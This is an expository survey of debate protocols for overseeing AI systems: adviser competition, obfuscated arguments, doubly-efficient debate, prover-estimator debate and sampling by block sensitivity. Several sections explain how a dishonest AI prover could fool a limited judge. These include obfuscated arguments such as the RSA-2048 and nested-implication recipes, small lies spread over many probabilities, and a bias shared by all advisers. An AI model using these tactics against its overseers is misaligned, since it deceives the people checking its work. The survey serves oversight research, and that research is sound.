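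Suppose each lawyer plans as if the other did not exist. The prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway. The defence lawyer calls every innocent client innocent, along with half of the guilty ones, the largest share for which the judge still acquits everyone called innocent. The judge's average utility is then 5/3, the same as for convicting everyone without hearing any evidence. If the lawyers respond to each other, the judge gets the maximum of 2 in every equilibrium, because the prosecutor would otherwise gain by exposing guilty clients.

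Debaters who care only about the verdict do not meet the convex-hull condition, because no weighted average of their payoffs depends on the truth. The no-evidence argument therefore still applies to them.

### A bias that all advisers share

Competition cannot remove a bias that every adviser has. Suppose the doctor now decides whether to prescribe a drug at all. Half of the patients are seriously ill, and get a benefit of 0.7 with a drug and 0.3 without one. The rest are mildly ill, and get 0.5 with a drug and 0.6 without one. Each model's utility is the patient's benefit, plus 0.2 if the doctor prescribes a drug. Without advice, the doctor prescribes to everyone, since that gives an average benefit of 0.60, compared with 0.45 for prescribing to no one.

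| | Patient's benefit | Each model's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor prescribes to everyone | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Doctor prescribes only to the seriously ill | 0.65 | 0.75 |

If neither model tells the doctor who is mildly ill, neither designer gains by starting to, so this is an equilibrium. Any weighted average of the models' utilities contains the same bonus of 0.2 for prescribing, no matter how many models share this bias. The smallest possible ε is therefore 0.1, and the theorem guarantees only 0.65 − 0.2 = 0.45, which is less than the doctor gets without any advice.

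An insurer's model has the opposite bias and loses 0.2 for every prescription. It gets 0.40 if the doctor prescribes to everyone and 0.55 if the doctor prescribes only to the seriously ill, so its designer would commit it to telling the truth.

It is also an equilibrium for both drug companies' models to disclose everything, because neither can hide what the other reveals. But both earn less this way than by keeping quiet, and the theory doesn't guarantee that they will choose full disclosure.

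Collina and colleagues suggest that the condition may also hold because alignment is hard. If each developer aims at the user's true utility and misses at random, the errors tend to cancel. For 10 actions, 100 states and an ε of 0.1, their formula gives about 530 models for 95% confidence. The errors must also be independent and average to zero, but models trained on similar data or with similar methods are likely to share some errors.

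### The extra conditions

The theorem also requires that the user's decision be the same whichever adviser switches to the user's preferred rule. This holds if each adviser alone could tell the user enough to find the best action. That is demanding, because every adviser must then have all the information that matters. The model meets this requirement by giving all advisers the same facts.

A second version of the theorem requires only that an aligned adviser could teach the user roughly how good each action is. But the user must report their beliefs honestly during the conversation and choose by "quantal response", which means taking better-looking actions more often instead of always taking the best-looking one. With quantal response, a small error in the user's beliefs changes the decision only slightly. The user's and advisers' information must also overlap enough that knowing one makes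 the other less valuable.

The guarantee in this version is weak for any realistic conversation. With only two actions, ε = 0 and a moderately careful user (a quantal-response parameter of 10), the bound still allows the user to fall about 0.3 short of the best possible utility, on a scale from 0 to 1, even after 10^23 rounds of conversation. Real conversations may go much better than this worst-case bound, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

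In the third version, the user evaluates all the advisers in advance and then deals only with the best one. The 2ε guarantee holds without any assumption about who knows what, because any designer can attract the user by offering the rule that an aligned adviser would use. The guarantee still requires designers to care about the user's decisions even when the user picks a competitor. A company that mainly wants the contract has a different utility, which may not satisfy the convex-hull condition.

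### Do real models fit the theory?

Collina and colleagues tested the convex-hull condition by having a language model rate 1,000 ethical scenarios. Ratings from one prompt stood in for the user's, and ratings from 100 rephrasings of it stood in for those of imperfectly aligned advisers. The best weighted average of the advisers had a mean squared error about 52% lower than that of the best single adviser. In a similar test with average human film ratings as the user's utility, the reduction was about 71%. The improvement on films depended on the weights, since an unweighted average did worse than the best single adviser.

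They also compared nine language models with people who had answered opinion surveys. Weighted combinations of the models again matched individual people better than any single model did.

These results are encouraging, but they measure average error, while the theorem requires a bound for every action in every state. The ethics test was also favourable because the user and the advisers were the same model with slightly different instructions.

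In another experiment, Collina and colleagues searched for equilibria in small games with up to six advisers, where the user deals only with the best one. The user's utility never fell below the theoretical bound, even in the worst equilibrium, and usually exceeded it. Adding just a second adviser helped considerably in most cases. The advisers were tables of payoffs with computed strategies, so the experiment tests the theorem but provides little evidence about how language models would compete. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that equilibria are hard to compute even in simpler games, and that the user in their model has to draw the right conclusions from everything the advisers say.

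Language models do not always play the equilibrium, even in a simple game with one adviser. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) told eight models a number between 0 and 1 and asked them to advise a receiver who wants to guess it. The models were told that their payoff was highest if the guess was too high by a fixed amount, called the bias. For a bias of 0.12, the most informative equilibrium has the adviser reveal only whether the number is below or above 0.26. The models instead usually stated the number plus the bias, so a receiver who knows this pattern can subtract the bias and recover the number.

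When told how many intervals the equilibrium has, the four reasoning models stated a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, depending on the model and the bias. The other four models almost never did. Playing the equilibrium would not have reduced a model's loss, because the receiver in the experiment had already learned to interpret each model's messages. With a bias of 0.12, a model's average loss is 0.014 if it reveals the number and 0.050 if it reveals only the interval. The experiment therefore does not show what these models would do if being vague reduced their loss.

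## When a lie costs more to refute than to tell

The right payments can motivate a prover to expose a lie, but they cannot help it find the lie. The PSPACE theorem for debate assumes optimal play, but a debate of 100 turns with two options per turn has about 10^30 possible endings, far too many for any person or computer to check. If the honest debater misses its winning move, the judge sees only that it lost.

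### Obfuscated arguments

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes how this problem arose when people debated physics problems in front of judges who reasoned carefully but knew little physics. At first, dishonest debaters succeeded with evasive or ambiguous answers, so Barnes and Christiano changed the rules to stop them. One new rule let a debater question an opponent's teammate who had not seen the later part of the debate, which made it harder for the opponent to shift the meaning of a term. But none of the rule changes stopped what Barnes and Christiano call obfuscated arguments.

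An obfuscated argument supports a false conclusion with many steps, nearly all of them true. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but neither knows which step is wrong. The honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being false. A dishonest critic can say the same about a long argument for a true conclusion, so the judge has trouble telling the two cases apart.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a public 617-digit number made by multiplying two secret primes. A computer can quickly show that the number is not prime without finding its factors. Suppose Alice claims it is prime. If a number is not prime, it has a prime factor no larger than its square root, so Alice divides the range up to the square root into a million intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of these claims is false. Bob knows this, but to find the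 false one he would have to locate a secret prime. If he picks at random, he has about a one-in-a-million chance of being right, and the debate must then continue inside an interval of about 10^302 numbers.

This trick might not fool a judge, because Bob could explain that factoring is much harder than testing for primes, so his failure to find a factor means little. The physics arguments had no similar feature that would expose the trick. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a debater could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they studied. The honest arguments were also long. One had about 30 steps when less than half of it was written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure about a step to side with the honest debater.

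They also give a recipe for such arguments in formal logic, where "X implies Y" is false only if X is true and Y is false. Alice wants to defend a false claim F. She picks a statement A that neither debater can settle and that is equally likely to be true or false. She then claims both "A" and "A implies F". One of these must be false, but nobody knows which. She can split each of them again with two more statements of this kind, B and C:

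| Which statements are true | The only false claim |
|---|---|
| A is false, B is true | B implies A |
| A is false, B is false | (B implies A) implies A |
| A is true, C is true | C implies (A implies F) |
| A is true, C is false | (C implies (A implies F)) implies (A implies F) |

After 20 rounds of splitting, the full argument has 2^20 (about a million) claims, and exactly one is false. Alice only has to state two claims per round, because the debate follows a single path. Bob chooses the path, but he has to guess in every round, so he reaches the false claim in about one debate in a million.

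The dishonest debater picks a sub-claim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if that answer is wrong. After many rounds, the debater is either defending a true claim or relying on a set of false assumptions that make it easy to argue for the wrong answer.

### The equilibrium between limited debaters

The false premise is that the debaters have unlimited computing power. If they did, Bob would settle A, B and C, trace the false claim to the last round and win every time. If Alice and Bob can use only strategies they can compute, the game still has an equilibrium, but the false claim wins almost every debate.

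Suppose the judge accepts Alice's answer unless Bob leads the debate to a false claim. Alice wins every time with an honest argument and about 99.9999% of the time with an obfuscated one. The utility gap, the amount she loses by lying, is about one millionth of the reward. The protocol is technically valid because its completeness error is 0 and its soundness error is just below 1. But the judge would have to repeat the debate about 727,000 times to have an even chance of catching the lie.

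The judge could instead reject any long argument that might hide a flaw. This stops the lie, but it also rejects true answers that need a long argument. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (UK AI Security Institute, 2025) points out that if debaters are trained under a rule that they lose whenever they cannot identify a flaw, a dishonest opponent can win by obfuscating. It therefore requires honesty to be the equilibrium for debaters with realistic computing limits.

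Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters work in polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA. This is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have reasonably short proofs that a fast verifier can check using random choices. The restriction matters because experts know many things that they cannot prove step by step to a layperson. A physicist may rightly be 90% sure of an answer from experience with similar problems, but that experience may not help to find the flaw in an argument built quite differently.

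### Writing out the whole computation

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, avoid obfuscation by making Alice write out every step. They call their method "doubly efficient" because the honest prover works in polynomial time and the judge does far less work than the prover. The honest prover must be able to win even if its opponent has unlimited time.

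The question is whether a given computation ends in "yes". The computation may be a computer program or a set of instructions in ordinary language, and some of its steps may ask for a human judgment. All parties know the instructions in advance. The debate then takes three steps:

1. Alice writes out the whole computation, including her prediction of every human answer.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong, and the earlier lines that it depends on.
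3. The judge reads those lines and checks the step, asking a person at most one question. Alice wins if the step is right, and Bob wins if it is wrong.

Suppose the question is whether at least three of the five comments in a program are misleading. The right answer is no, but Alice says yes.

| Comment | Correct answer and running count | Alice's answer and running count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Misleading, 1 | Misleading, 1 |
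| 2 | Fine, 1 | Fine, 1 |
| 3 | Fine, 1 | Misleading, 2 |
| 4 | Misleading, 2 | Misleading, 3 |
| 5 | Fine, 2 | Fine, 3 |

Bob does the same computation and challenges the first line where Alice's version differs from his. The judge shows comment 3 to a person, who says it is fine, and Bob wins. Bob would have lost if he had challenged line 4, because its count, though wrong, follows correctly from Alice's line 3.

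Bob can always win against a false claim this way. Alice's version must end in "yes" while the correct one ends in "no", so they must differ at some first line. Every line before it is correct, so that line does not follow from them. If Alice's claim is true, she can write out the correct computation and survive any challenge.

The resource requirements below assume that the computation has T steps and each human question has length l. O(...) means "at most a fixed multiple of".

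| | Cost |
|---|---|
| Work for each honest prover | O(T log T) |
| Work for the judge | O(l log T) |
| Questions to a person | At most 1 |

The logarithm comes from naming positions in the text, since picking out one of a million steps takes 20 bits. *Debate is efficient with your time* gives the exact number of bits the judge reads for a computation made of simple logic gates. With 2^20 gates, the judge reads 23 bits: 20 for the position of the challenged gate, one for its claimed output and two for its inputs.

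This version lets the judge skip most of what Alice writes. If the judge has to read everything the provers send, the provers can use the halving method from the prime-counting debate. The judge's work is then O(S log T), where S is the amount of memory the computation uses.

### Why extra computing power does not help the liar

In an obfuscated argument, Alice chooses how to break up the question, and she can choose steps that Bob can't check. In doubly-efficient debate, the instructions fix the steps, and Bob can work out the correct content of every line by following them once. However long Alice spends designing a false version, Bob only has to compare it with his own.

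The prover with the right answer can win whatever its opponent does, and its winning strategy takes little more computation than solving the problem. So limiting both provers to polynomial time does not change who wins. If Alice can choose which answer to defend, her utility is 1 for the truth and 0 for a lie against an honest Bob, so the utility gap is as large as possible.

The method also saves human labour in training. The provers predict human answers from what they have learned, and only the judge's question goes to a person. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a model that drafts contracts, where one misplaced comma can cost millions. A person would check a single disputed passage instead of the whole contract. Once the model is in use, users trust Alice's answer without any human check, as long as Bob finds no fault with it.

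Bob is essential for questions that depend on human judgment. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate assumes two equally able provers, one of them truthful, and look for ways to use only one. They explain that this cannot work for every computation, because if one wrong human answer can change the result, a verifier without Bob has to check every answer. If the result stays the same when a small share ε of the answers is wrong, the verifier can check a sample instead, and a single prover is enough. In one version of their protocol, the number of questions grows in proportion to 1/ε.

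### When people disagree

People often answer the same question differently, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also treat each human answer as random. At every step, Alice now states the probability of a "yes", and the provers draw the answer at random with that probability. To do so, each picks a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's, and they add the two and drop the whole-number part. The result is random as long as one of them picks at random, so Alice cannot steer it.

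Bob can stop the debate at any step if he thinks Alice's probability is wrong. The judge then asks many people that one question and compares their answers with her probability. Suppose Alice is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and she must leave out studies with clear flaws. She leaves one out and says that three quarters of people would see a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, the judge asks a sample of people, and Alice wins if the share who see a clear flaw is close enough to three quarters.

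Alice could still cheat by changing every probability slightly. Suppose the computation ends in "yes" only if all 1,000 questions get a "yes", and each has a 0.999 probability of getting one. The true chance of a final "yes" is about 37%. If Alice states a probability of 1 for every question, the calculated chance is 100%, even though each probability she states is off by only 0.001.

The theorem therefore requires the computation to be K-Lipschitz, which means that changing the probabilities of the human answers by at most δ changes the probability of a final "yes" by less than Kδ. In the example, K has to be above 630. If the computation instead takes the majority of 1,001 answers, each "yes" with probability 0.75, K is only about 3.5.

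The protocol makes Alice's figures accurate to within 1/(150K), so all her small lies together can change the final probability by at most 1/150. The theorem covers computations that end in "yes" more than two thirds of the time if the claim is true and less than one third of the time if it is false. The judge accepts true claims with probability at least 3/5 and false ones with probability at most 2/5, and repeating the debate widens this gap.

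The judge needs O(K²) human answers, and the provers' work rises to O(K²T log T). Debate therefore saves human effort on long computations only if K grows more slowly than the square root of T. The constants in the published protocol are also so large that the judge needs about 20 million answers to check one step, even if K is 1. The theorem shows how the work grows, but a practical version would need far smaller constants.

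### What the guarantee leaves out

Alice may also have to find a solution before defending it, such as a plan for the caffeine review. Brown-Cohen and colleagues let her state the plan along with a justification, and the debate then covers the computation that checks both. The judge's workload stays essentially the same. But in the theorem the honest prover is given a correct plan, so the result doesn't account for how hard the plan is to find.

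Both provers also have to predict human judgments accurately. If Bob predicts them badly, he may challenge a correct step and miss a wrong one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether approximate predictions would be enough.

The most serious limit is the length of what Alice has to write. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) compares her task to that of a programmer who must document how and why every piece of code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. A model may also reach its answer by shortcuts that people cannot check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) considers a model that has learned efficient shortcuts from its training data, when a version of its reasoning that people could follow would be as long as the data. Such a text might be far too long to write even if it were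 only polynomially longer than the model's own reasoning.

The obvious remedy is to expand only the disputed step. Suppose the model needs 10,000 steps, and each would take another 10,000 to explain to a person, so a full explanation would have 100 million steps. If Alice writes out her 10,000 steps and explains only the one that Bob challenges, she needs 20,000.

But this makes obfuscation possible again, because Alice can now include steps that neither prover can check. One of her 10,000 steps might be false, like one of the million claims about RSA-2048, and Bob would not know which to challenge. Checking them all would take as much work as the full explanation.

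*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explores a way for Bob to expose this bluff. He multiplies two primes he has chosen and asks a fresh copy of Alice, which has not seen the debate, about the product. If the copy claims that no interval contains a factor, Bob knows which claim is false and can prove it. This requires that the copy be unable to tell Bob's number from the kind that comes up in the debate.

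Bob must also be able to make a problem of the right kind with a known answer. For some puzzles based on cryptographic hash functions, which scramble data in a way that is hard to reverse, that is as hard as solving one. The copy could also reply that it doesn't know, which would count against Alice only if Bob's problem were about as hard as hers. Nobody has found a useful way to state that condition precisely. Later protocols still expand only disputed steps, but Alice loses if a few hidden errors could overturn her argument.

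## Protocols that rule out fragile arguments

Bob loses to an obfuscated argument because he has to name the false step and cannot find it. He may still be able to estimate how likely each step is to be false. He only has to give these estimates in prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025 and corrected in July 2026.

### Betting against Bob's estimates

Alice, the prover, gives a yes-or-no answer to a question. Bob, the estimator, states the probability that the right answer is yes. The two then play d rounds:

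1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
2. She splits the claim into q sub-claims. A rule that everyone accepted beforehand turns the answers to the sub-claims into an answer to the claim, for example "yes if most of them are true".
3. Bob gives a probability to every possible pattern of answers. These imply a probability for each sub-claim and a new probability for the claim itself.
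4. If the new probability differs from the old one in the direction Alice named, she wins the difference, multiplied by the stake for that round. If it differs in the other direction, she loses that amount.
5. Alice picks one sub-claim, which becomes the current claim.

After the last round, a person judges the claim that remains. Alice wins or loses the difference between Bob's probability and this verdict, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. She also receives an opening reward, which is larger on average when Bob considers her answer more probable. Bob's payoff is the negative of hers, so the game is zero-sum.

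The stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round and end at 1 for the human verdict. The opening payment is at most 1/ρ^(d+1). Suppose there is one round, ρ is 4, and the question is whether most of 99 published studies are sound and show that a drug works. Sixty-six of them meet both conditions, and Alice truthfully says yes.

| Bob's estimates | Opening payment | Round 1 | Human verdict | Alice's average total |
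|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest throughout | 0.0625 | 0 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| Says 20% for the main claim, then tells the truth about the studies | 0.0125 | 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 | 0 | 0.2125 |
| Says 20% and keeps his story consistent | 0.0125 | 0 | At least 0.206 | At least 0.219 |

In the last row, Bob has to claim an 80% chance that at least 17 of the 66 good studies are bad, because fewer would leave the majority intact. His average error across the 66 studies is then at least 0.8 × 17/66 = 0.206, and Alice picks the study where it is largest. Bob can delay the point where his argument fails, but the stakes are then higher.

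Now suppose Alice lies. Bob can beat her argument without finding the flaw. It needs ten sub-claims to be true, but exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says that exactly one is false, and he gives the main claim a probability of 0 and each sub-claim a probability of 90%. If Alice picks a sub-claim and bets that 90% is too low, she wins 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, so she gains nothing on average.

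### Stability

An honest Alice can rely on this game only if her argument does not depend on a few sub-claims. Suppose that only 50 of the 99 studies support the drug. Bob can say that the main claim is false because exactly one of those 50 studies is bad. He gives each a 2% chance of being the bad one. His story is consistent, and he is wrong about each study by only 0.02. Alice's payoff falls from 0.0625 to 0.02, so Bob gains by lying.

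Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require stability. Let z be the true answers to the sub-claims, z′ a random pattern of answers, and M the agreed rule. The argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε > 0:

If P(z′ᵢ ≠ zᵢ) ≤ ε for every sub-claim i, then P(M(z′) ≠ M(z)) ≤ ρε.

In words, if each sub-claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance. The argument from 66 studies is stable for ρ = 4, but the argument from 50 studies is stable only if ρ is at least 50. The 2025 version of the paper defined stability by the probability of each sub-claim given the earlier ones, which led to an error in the main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error and joined the authors to fix it.

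The protection against lies does not depend on stability. If Alice has only a fragile argument for a true claim, she loses, and the verifier misses a right answer but does not accept a wrong one. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) gives the example of a code change that puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. The change is probably full of bugs, but even its author may not know where they are, so a reviewer has good reason to reject it.

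Researchers disagree about how much this requirement gives up. Beth Barnes, who described the obfuscation problem in 2020, replied to Brown-Cohen and Irving that it excludes every argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs all of its steps. If q steps must all be right, ρ is q. Barnes also said that the original problem was to tell long honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and that a judge could always have stayed safe by rejecting both. She considers the protocol impressive technical work that makes little progress on this problem. Irving agreed, and wants more experiments on how often stable arguments exist. Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that claims divide neatly into mathematical sub-claims, which debaters would prove in a form that a computer can check, and claims that rest on many pieces of evidence, for which they would use debate.

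Alice must also know the answers to the sub-claims she uses. Irving explained that without this condition, stability would be easy to achieve but worthless. Anyone could rewrite a claim in terms of polynomials, which would spread the evidence over a huge number of sub-claims, but no debater would know which of them were true.

### What Bob has to know about Alice

The theorem against lying says that for every strategy of Alice's there is a strategy for Bob, not much harder to compute than hers, that holds her to:

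Alice's average payoff ≤ (share of questions she answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η

The margin η shrinks as Bob's computing power grows. An honest Alice who has stable arguments earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1), so she does best by being right as often as she can.

This claim is about averages over the questions that come up in training. Bob's estimate for a particular question may be badly wrong, and Alice may then gain by giving a false answer. A user therefore cannot rely on the result of a single debate, though as a reward it favours the truth in the long run.

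The proof constructs Bob's strategy from Alice's. It starts with a Bob who considers all patterns of answers equally likely. If a test based on Alice's behaviour can distinguish Bob's probabilities from the truth, the proof adjusts those probabilities to remove the difference, then looks for another such test. A standard result about gradient descent limits the number of adjustments, and once they end, Alice has no profitable bets left. But nobody can carry out this procedure, because each adjustment requires the true answers. The theorem shows that a good enough Bob exists, but training still has to find him.

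Bob also has to know what Alice knows, and the theorem lets him consult her strategy as often as he likes. Irving expects that in practice Alice cannot hide things from Bob if they are similar models and he can also read her reasoning or context. If Alice is a stronger model, she may see which of Bob's estimates are wrong when he cannot, and then the guarantee no longer holds.

Bob's strategy depends on Alice's, so the result is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits first and Bob responds. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that in every approximate equilibrium of this kind, Alice answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly. This holds if stability and Alice's knowledge of the sub-claims each fail on at most a fraction ε/ρ^(d+1) of the questions. For ρ = 4, five rounds and 95% accuracy, each can fail on at most about one question in 410,000.

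The bound on Bob's computing power is also large. It grows with 2^(3q), because he assigns a probability to each of the 2^q patterns, and for 99 sub-claims that factor alone exceeds 10^89. It also grows with d²/η². With ρ = 4 and five rounds, η must be below 0.1/4,096 to make an Alice who is wrong on 10% of questions earn less than an honest one, so d²/η² is more than 40 billion. A trained Bob might need far less computing power, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

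### Sampling where a lie must be

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, replace Bob's estimates with a random choice. Three of them also worked on the corrected version of prover-estimator debate, together with their fourth author, Jonah Brown-Cohen. Their debate starts with Alice's answer to the question and then repeats these steps for d levels:

1. Alice splits the current claim into q sub-claims and answers each of them. She loses at once if the agreed rule does not turn these answers into her answer to the claim.
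2. Bob calculates how few errors could overturn the result. If the argument is too fragile, Alice loses at once.
3. Otherwise Bob draws one sub-claim at random, with probabilities that the calculation gives him, and it becomes the current claim.

At the bottom, a person judges the last sub-claim, and Alice wins if the person agrees with her.

Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 studies support the drug. If her conclusion that a majority support it is false, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random, without an opinion about any study, and his chance of hitting a false claim is at least 17/66, or about 26%. If Alice says that only 50 studies support the drug, one false claim is enough to overturn the majority, and Bob's chance may be as low as 1/50.

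The general measure behind this is fractional block sensitivity. Write f for the agreed rule and z for Alice's stated answers. A set B of sub-claims is a sensitive block if reversing all of her answers in B, and no others, changes the result of f. The fractional block sensitivity of f at z is the solution of a linear program, a type of optimisation problem in which all the conditions are sums:

- Maximise Σ w_B over all sensitive blocks B.
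- Every w_B must be at least 0.
- For each sub-claim i, the weights w_B of the blocks that contain i must add up to at most 1.

Every linear program has a dual, a second program with the same optimal value. This one gives weights to sub-claims instead of blocks:

- Minimise Σ tᵢ over all sub-claims i.
- Every tᵢ must be at least 0.
- For each sensitive block B, the weights tᵢ of the sub-claims in B must add up to at least 1.

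The two programs describe the two players' strategies in a game of hide-and-seek. A liar picks a sensitive block to lie about, and Bob picks a sub-claim. If the programs' common value is ρ, the liar can divide the weights w_B by ρ and use them as probabilities, so that each sub-claim is false with probability at most 1/ρ. Bob can do the same with the weights tᵢ and hit every sensitive block with probability at least 1/ρ, so neither can do better against a skilled opponent.

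Bob gives each of the 66 studies a weight of 1/17 and each of the other 33 a weight of 0. Every sensitive block contains at least 17 of the 66, so its weight is at least 1. The total weight of all 99 studies is 66/17, or about 3.9. If two thirds of the studies remain in favour, this total approaches 4 as the number of studies grows.

The weights need not be equal. Suppose a program is ready for release if its licence is valid and at least two of three test suites pass, and Alice claims that the licence is valid and all three suites pass. The sensitive blocks include the licence alone and any two test suites. Bob's best weights are 1 for the licence and 1/2 for each suite, which add up to 2.5. He therefore checks the licence with probability 0.4 and each suite with probability 0.2, and catches any lie that affects the conclusion at least 40% of the time. If he checked each of the four claims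 with equal probability, he would catch a false claim about the licence only 25% of the time.

Finding the weights is easy when the sub-claims all play the same role, as in a vote. In general, the program can have a condition for every set of sub-claims, and 99 sub-claims form about 6 × 10^29 sets. Bob's calculation therefore takes little compute only if the rule is simple or there are few sub-claims.

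### The chance of catching a lie

The proof that Bob's sampling works follows a false answer down the tree:

1. Suppose Alice's answer to the current claim is false, and her argument has passed both checks. Let B be the set of sub-claims that she has answered wrongly.
2. If she reversed her answers in B, they would all be right, and the rule would give the right answer to the claim. That differs from her answer, so B is a sensitive block.
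3. The weights in B add up to at least 1 and all the weights to at most ρ. Bob therefore draws a sub-claim from B with probability at least 1/ρ.
4. The next claim is then one that Alice has answered falsely, and the argument applies again.

Each step holds regardless of what happened earlier, so adapting to Bob's choices does not help Alice. After d levels, the debate has reached a false answer with probability at least ρ^−d, and the person at the bottom level rejects it.

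This chance depends mostly on how much evidence Alice has to spare. The table assumes that all five levels of the debate look the same and that the liar tells as few lies as possible.

| Rule and Alice's answers | False answers needed | Bob's chance per level | Liar caught after five levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, 99 of 99 true | 50 | 51% | 1 in 30 |
| Majority, 66 of 99 true | 17 | 26% | 1 in 882 |
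| Majority, 60 of 99 true | 11 | 18% | 1 in about 4,800 |
| Majority, 50 of 99 true | 1 | 2% | 1 in about 310 million |
| All 99 must be true | 1 | 1% | 1 in 9.5 billion |

If ρ were set at 4, the rules would bar the third argument and the last two. Alice would then have to look for a better argument, which may not exist. A designer who raises ρ admits more true claims but needs more runs to catch a lie.

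### Honesty against every opponent

Li and colleagues describe honesty as a dominant strategy for both debaters, whereas prover-estimator debate guarantees only a Stackelberg equilibrium. The description is exactly right for Alice, because if she knows the right answer and a stable argument for it, she wins every debate whatever Bob does, and no strategy can do better. This holds for each question separately, so she gains nothing by answering a few hard ones wrongly.

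The term applies more loosely to Bob. His sampling rule guarantees a chance of ρ^−d against every liar, but it is not always his best reply. If he knew that Alice always lies about the first 17 studies on the list, he could pick one of those and win every time. The rule is useful because he can follow it without knowing anything about her.

During training in prover-estimator debate, a Bob who does well against an earlier version of Alice may be useless against the current one. If he lags behind, Alice earns rewards for false arguments that a better-trained Bob would have beaten. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore advise updating Bob several times for each update to Alice. In the newer protocol, an ordinary program can play Bob, because he only solves a linear program and draws a random number. Alice then learns against an opponent that never changes. Li and colleagues expect this to be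 much more stable, although they have not tried it.

The one attempt to train prover-estimator debate end to end went badly. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) used separate copies of a one-billion-parameter language model as prover and estimator, on multiple-choice questions about long texts. They updated the estimator in every iteration and the prover in every fifth, so that the estimator could keep up. Larger commercial models judged the final sub-claims. After 100 iterations, the estimator's accuracy was still around 60%, and the prover had barely changed. Models with three and eight billion parameters did no better.

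Guan and Hou conclude that training may not be able to find an equilibrium that exists in theory, and they do not regard the theory as refuted. Their experiment cannot show how much of the failure was due to the Stackelberg structure, because the provers' sub-claims often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and the verdicts at the bottom of the debate were noisy. In the debate they print, the estimator put nearly everything at about 50%, even though it had the text. A fixed sampling rule would not have helped a prover that could not build an argument.

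### A small reward for the truth

A dominant strategy can still be hard to learn if it is only slightly better than the alternative. With ρ = 4 and five levels, the guaranteed chance of catching a liar is 1/4^5, or 1 in 1,024. If a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, honesty earns Alice 1 per debate and lying can earn her about 0.999. If she lies in 100 debates with that chance of being caught in each, Bob catches none of the lies about 91% of the time, and the model learns that lying is rewarded as much as honesty. If a false answer also saves Alice effort worth more than a thousandth of a win, lying is her better strategy.

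A larger penalty does not solve this. If Alice loses 1,024 points whenever Bob catches her, her average loss from lying rises to about one point, but she is still penalized in only one of every 1,024 debates. Prover-estimator debate has the same weakness. With ρ = 4 and five rounds, an honest Alice is guaranteed a payoff of only 1/4,096, while the human verdict alone can change her payoff by up to 1.

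The remedy is to repeat the debate about each answer and accept the answer only if Alice wins every time. About 710 debates give the verifier an even chance of catching a lie, and about 4,700 give a 99% chance. Each debate ends with one human judgment. Checking all 99^5 leaves of the full tree would take about 9.5 billion judgments, roughly two million times as many as 4,700 debates need. Alice also doesn't have to answer most of the tree, because each debate requires only her answers to the 99 sub-claims at each of the five levels it passes through.

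So the protocol makes an otherwise impossible check possible, but the check takes 4,700 judgments. That may be reasonable for one important decision, such as whether to release a drug, but it is a lot for one training example. Shallower debates and better-supported arguments help far more than cleverer play would. For example, with two levels instead of five, Bob catches the same liar in at least 1 run out of 16.

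### Why no sampling method can do much better

Li and colleagues also prove that this number of questions is close to the lowest possible. They consider a checker that combines an honest Bob and the judge, sees Alice's entire tree and may ask a person any m questions about its leaves. If the sensitivity is at least ρ at every point of the tree, some other set of human answers reverses the conclusion but changes the checker's chance of accepting by at most m/ρ^d. A checker that is right at least 99% of the time with both sets of answers therefore needs at least 0.98 × ρ^d questions. For ρ = 4 and five levels (d = 5), that is 1,004 questions.

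The proof uses the liar's strategy in hide-and-seek. Whatever method the checker uses, it asks about some leaves more often than others. At the top of the tree, the liar can find a sensitive block that receives at most 1/ρ of the checker's questions. Each sub-claim in that block has another such block, and so on down to the leaves. Reversing the human answers at those leaves would reverse the conclusion, but a checker that never asked about them would see no difference.

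Doubly-efficient debate does not break this limit, even though it asks a person only one question, because the proof also counts Bob's own predictions of human answers as questions. In the five-level example, he would make 9.5 billion of them.

The result assumes that human judgment is a black box, meaning that the only way to learn a person's answer is to ask. It also requires that the leaves all be different questions. If the 99 leaves of an argument were the same question, a single answer would settle them all. Real judgments fall somewhere between these two cases. Someone who rejects one study because of its statistical method will probably reject others that use it, and a Bob who had noticed this could use it to decide where to look for lies. No theorem yet covers such a Bob. Li and colleagues think the black-box assumption is the next one to drop, but they doubt that the classical way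 around it would work, because it would require something like the source code of a person's judgment.

### Doing without the second prover

If an ordinary program can play Bob, the verifier can run that program itself. The protocol then has one prover, a completeness error of 0 for questions on which Alice has a stable argument, and a soundness error of at most 1 − ρ^−d per run. A second AI system is still useful where the agreed rule is too vague for a program to analyse. It is also useful if it can recognise the bad study, because it can then go straight to that study, while a program would find it only by chance.

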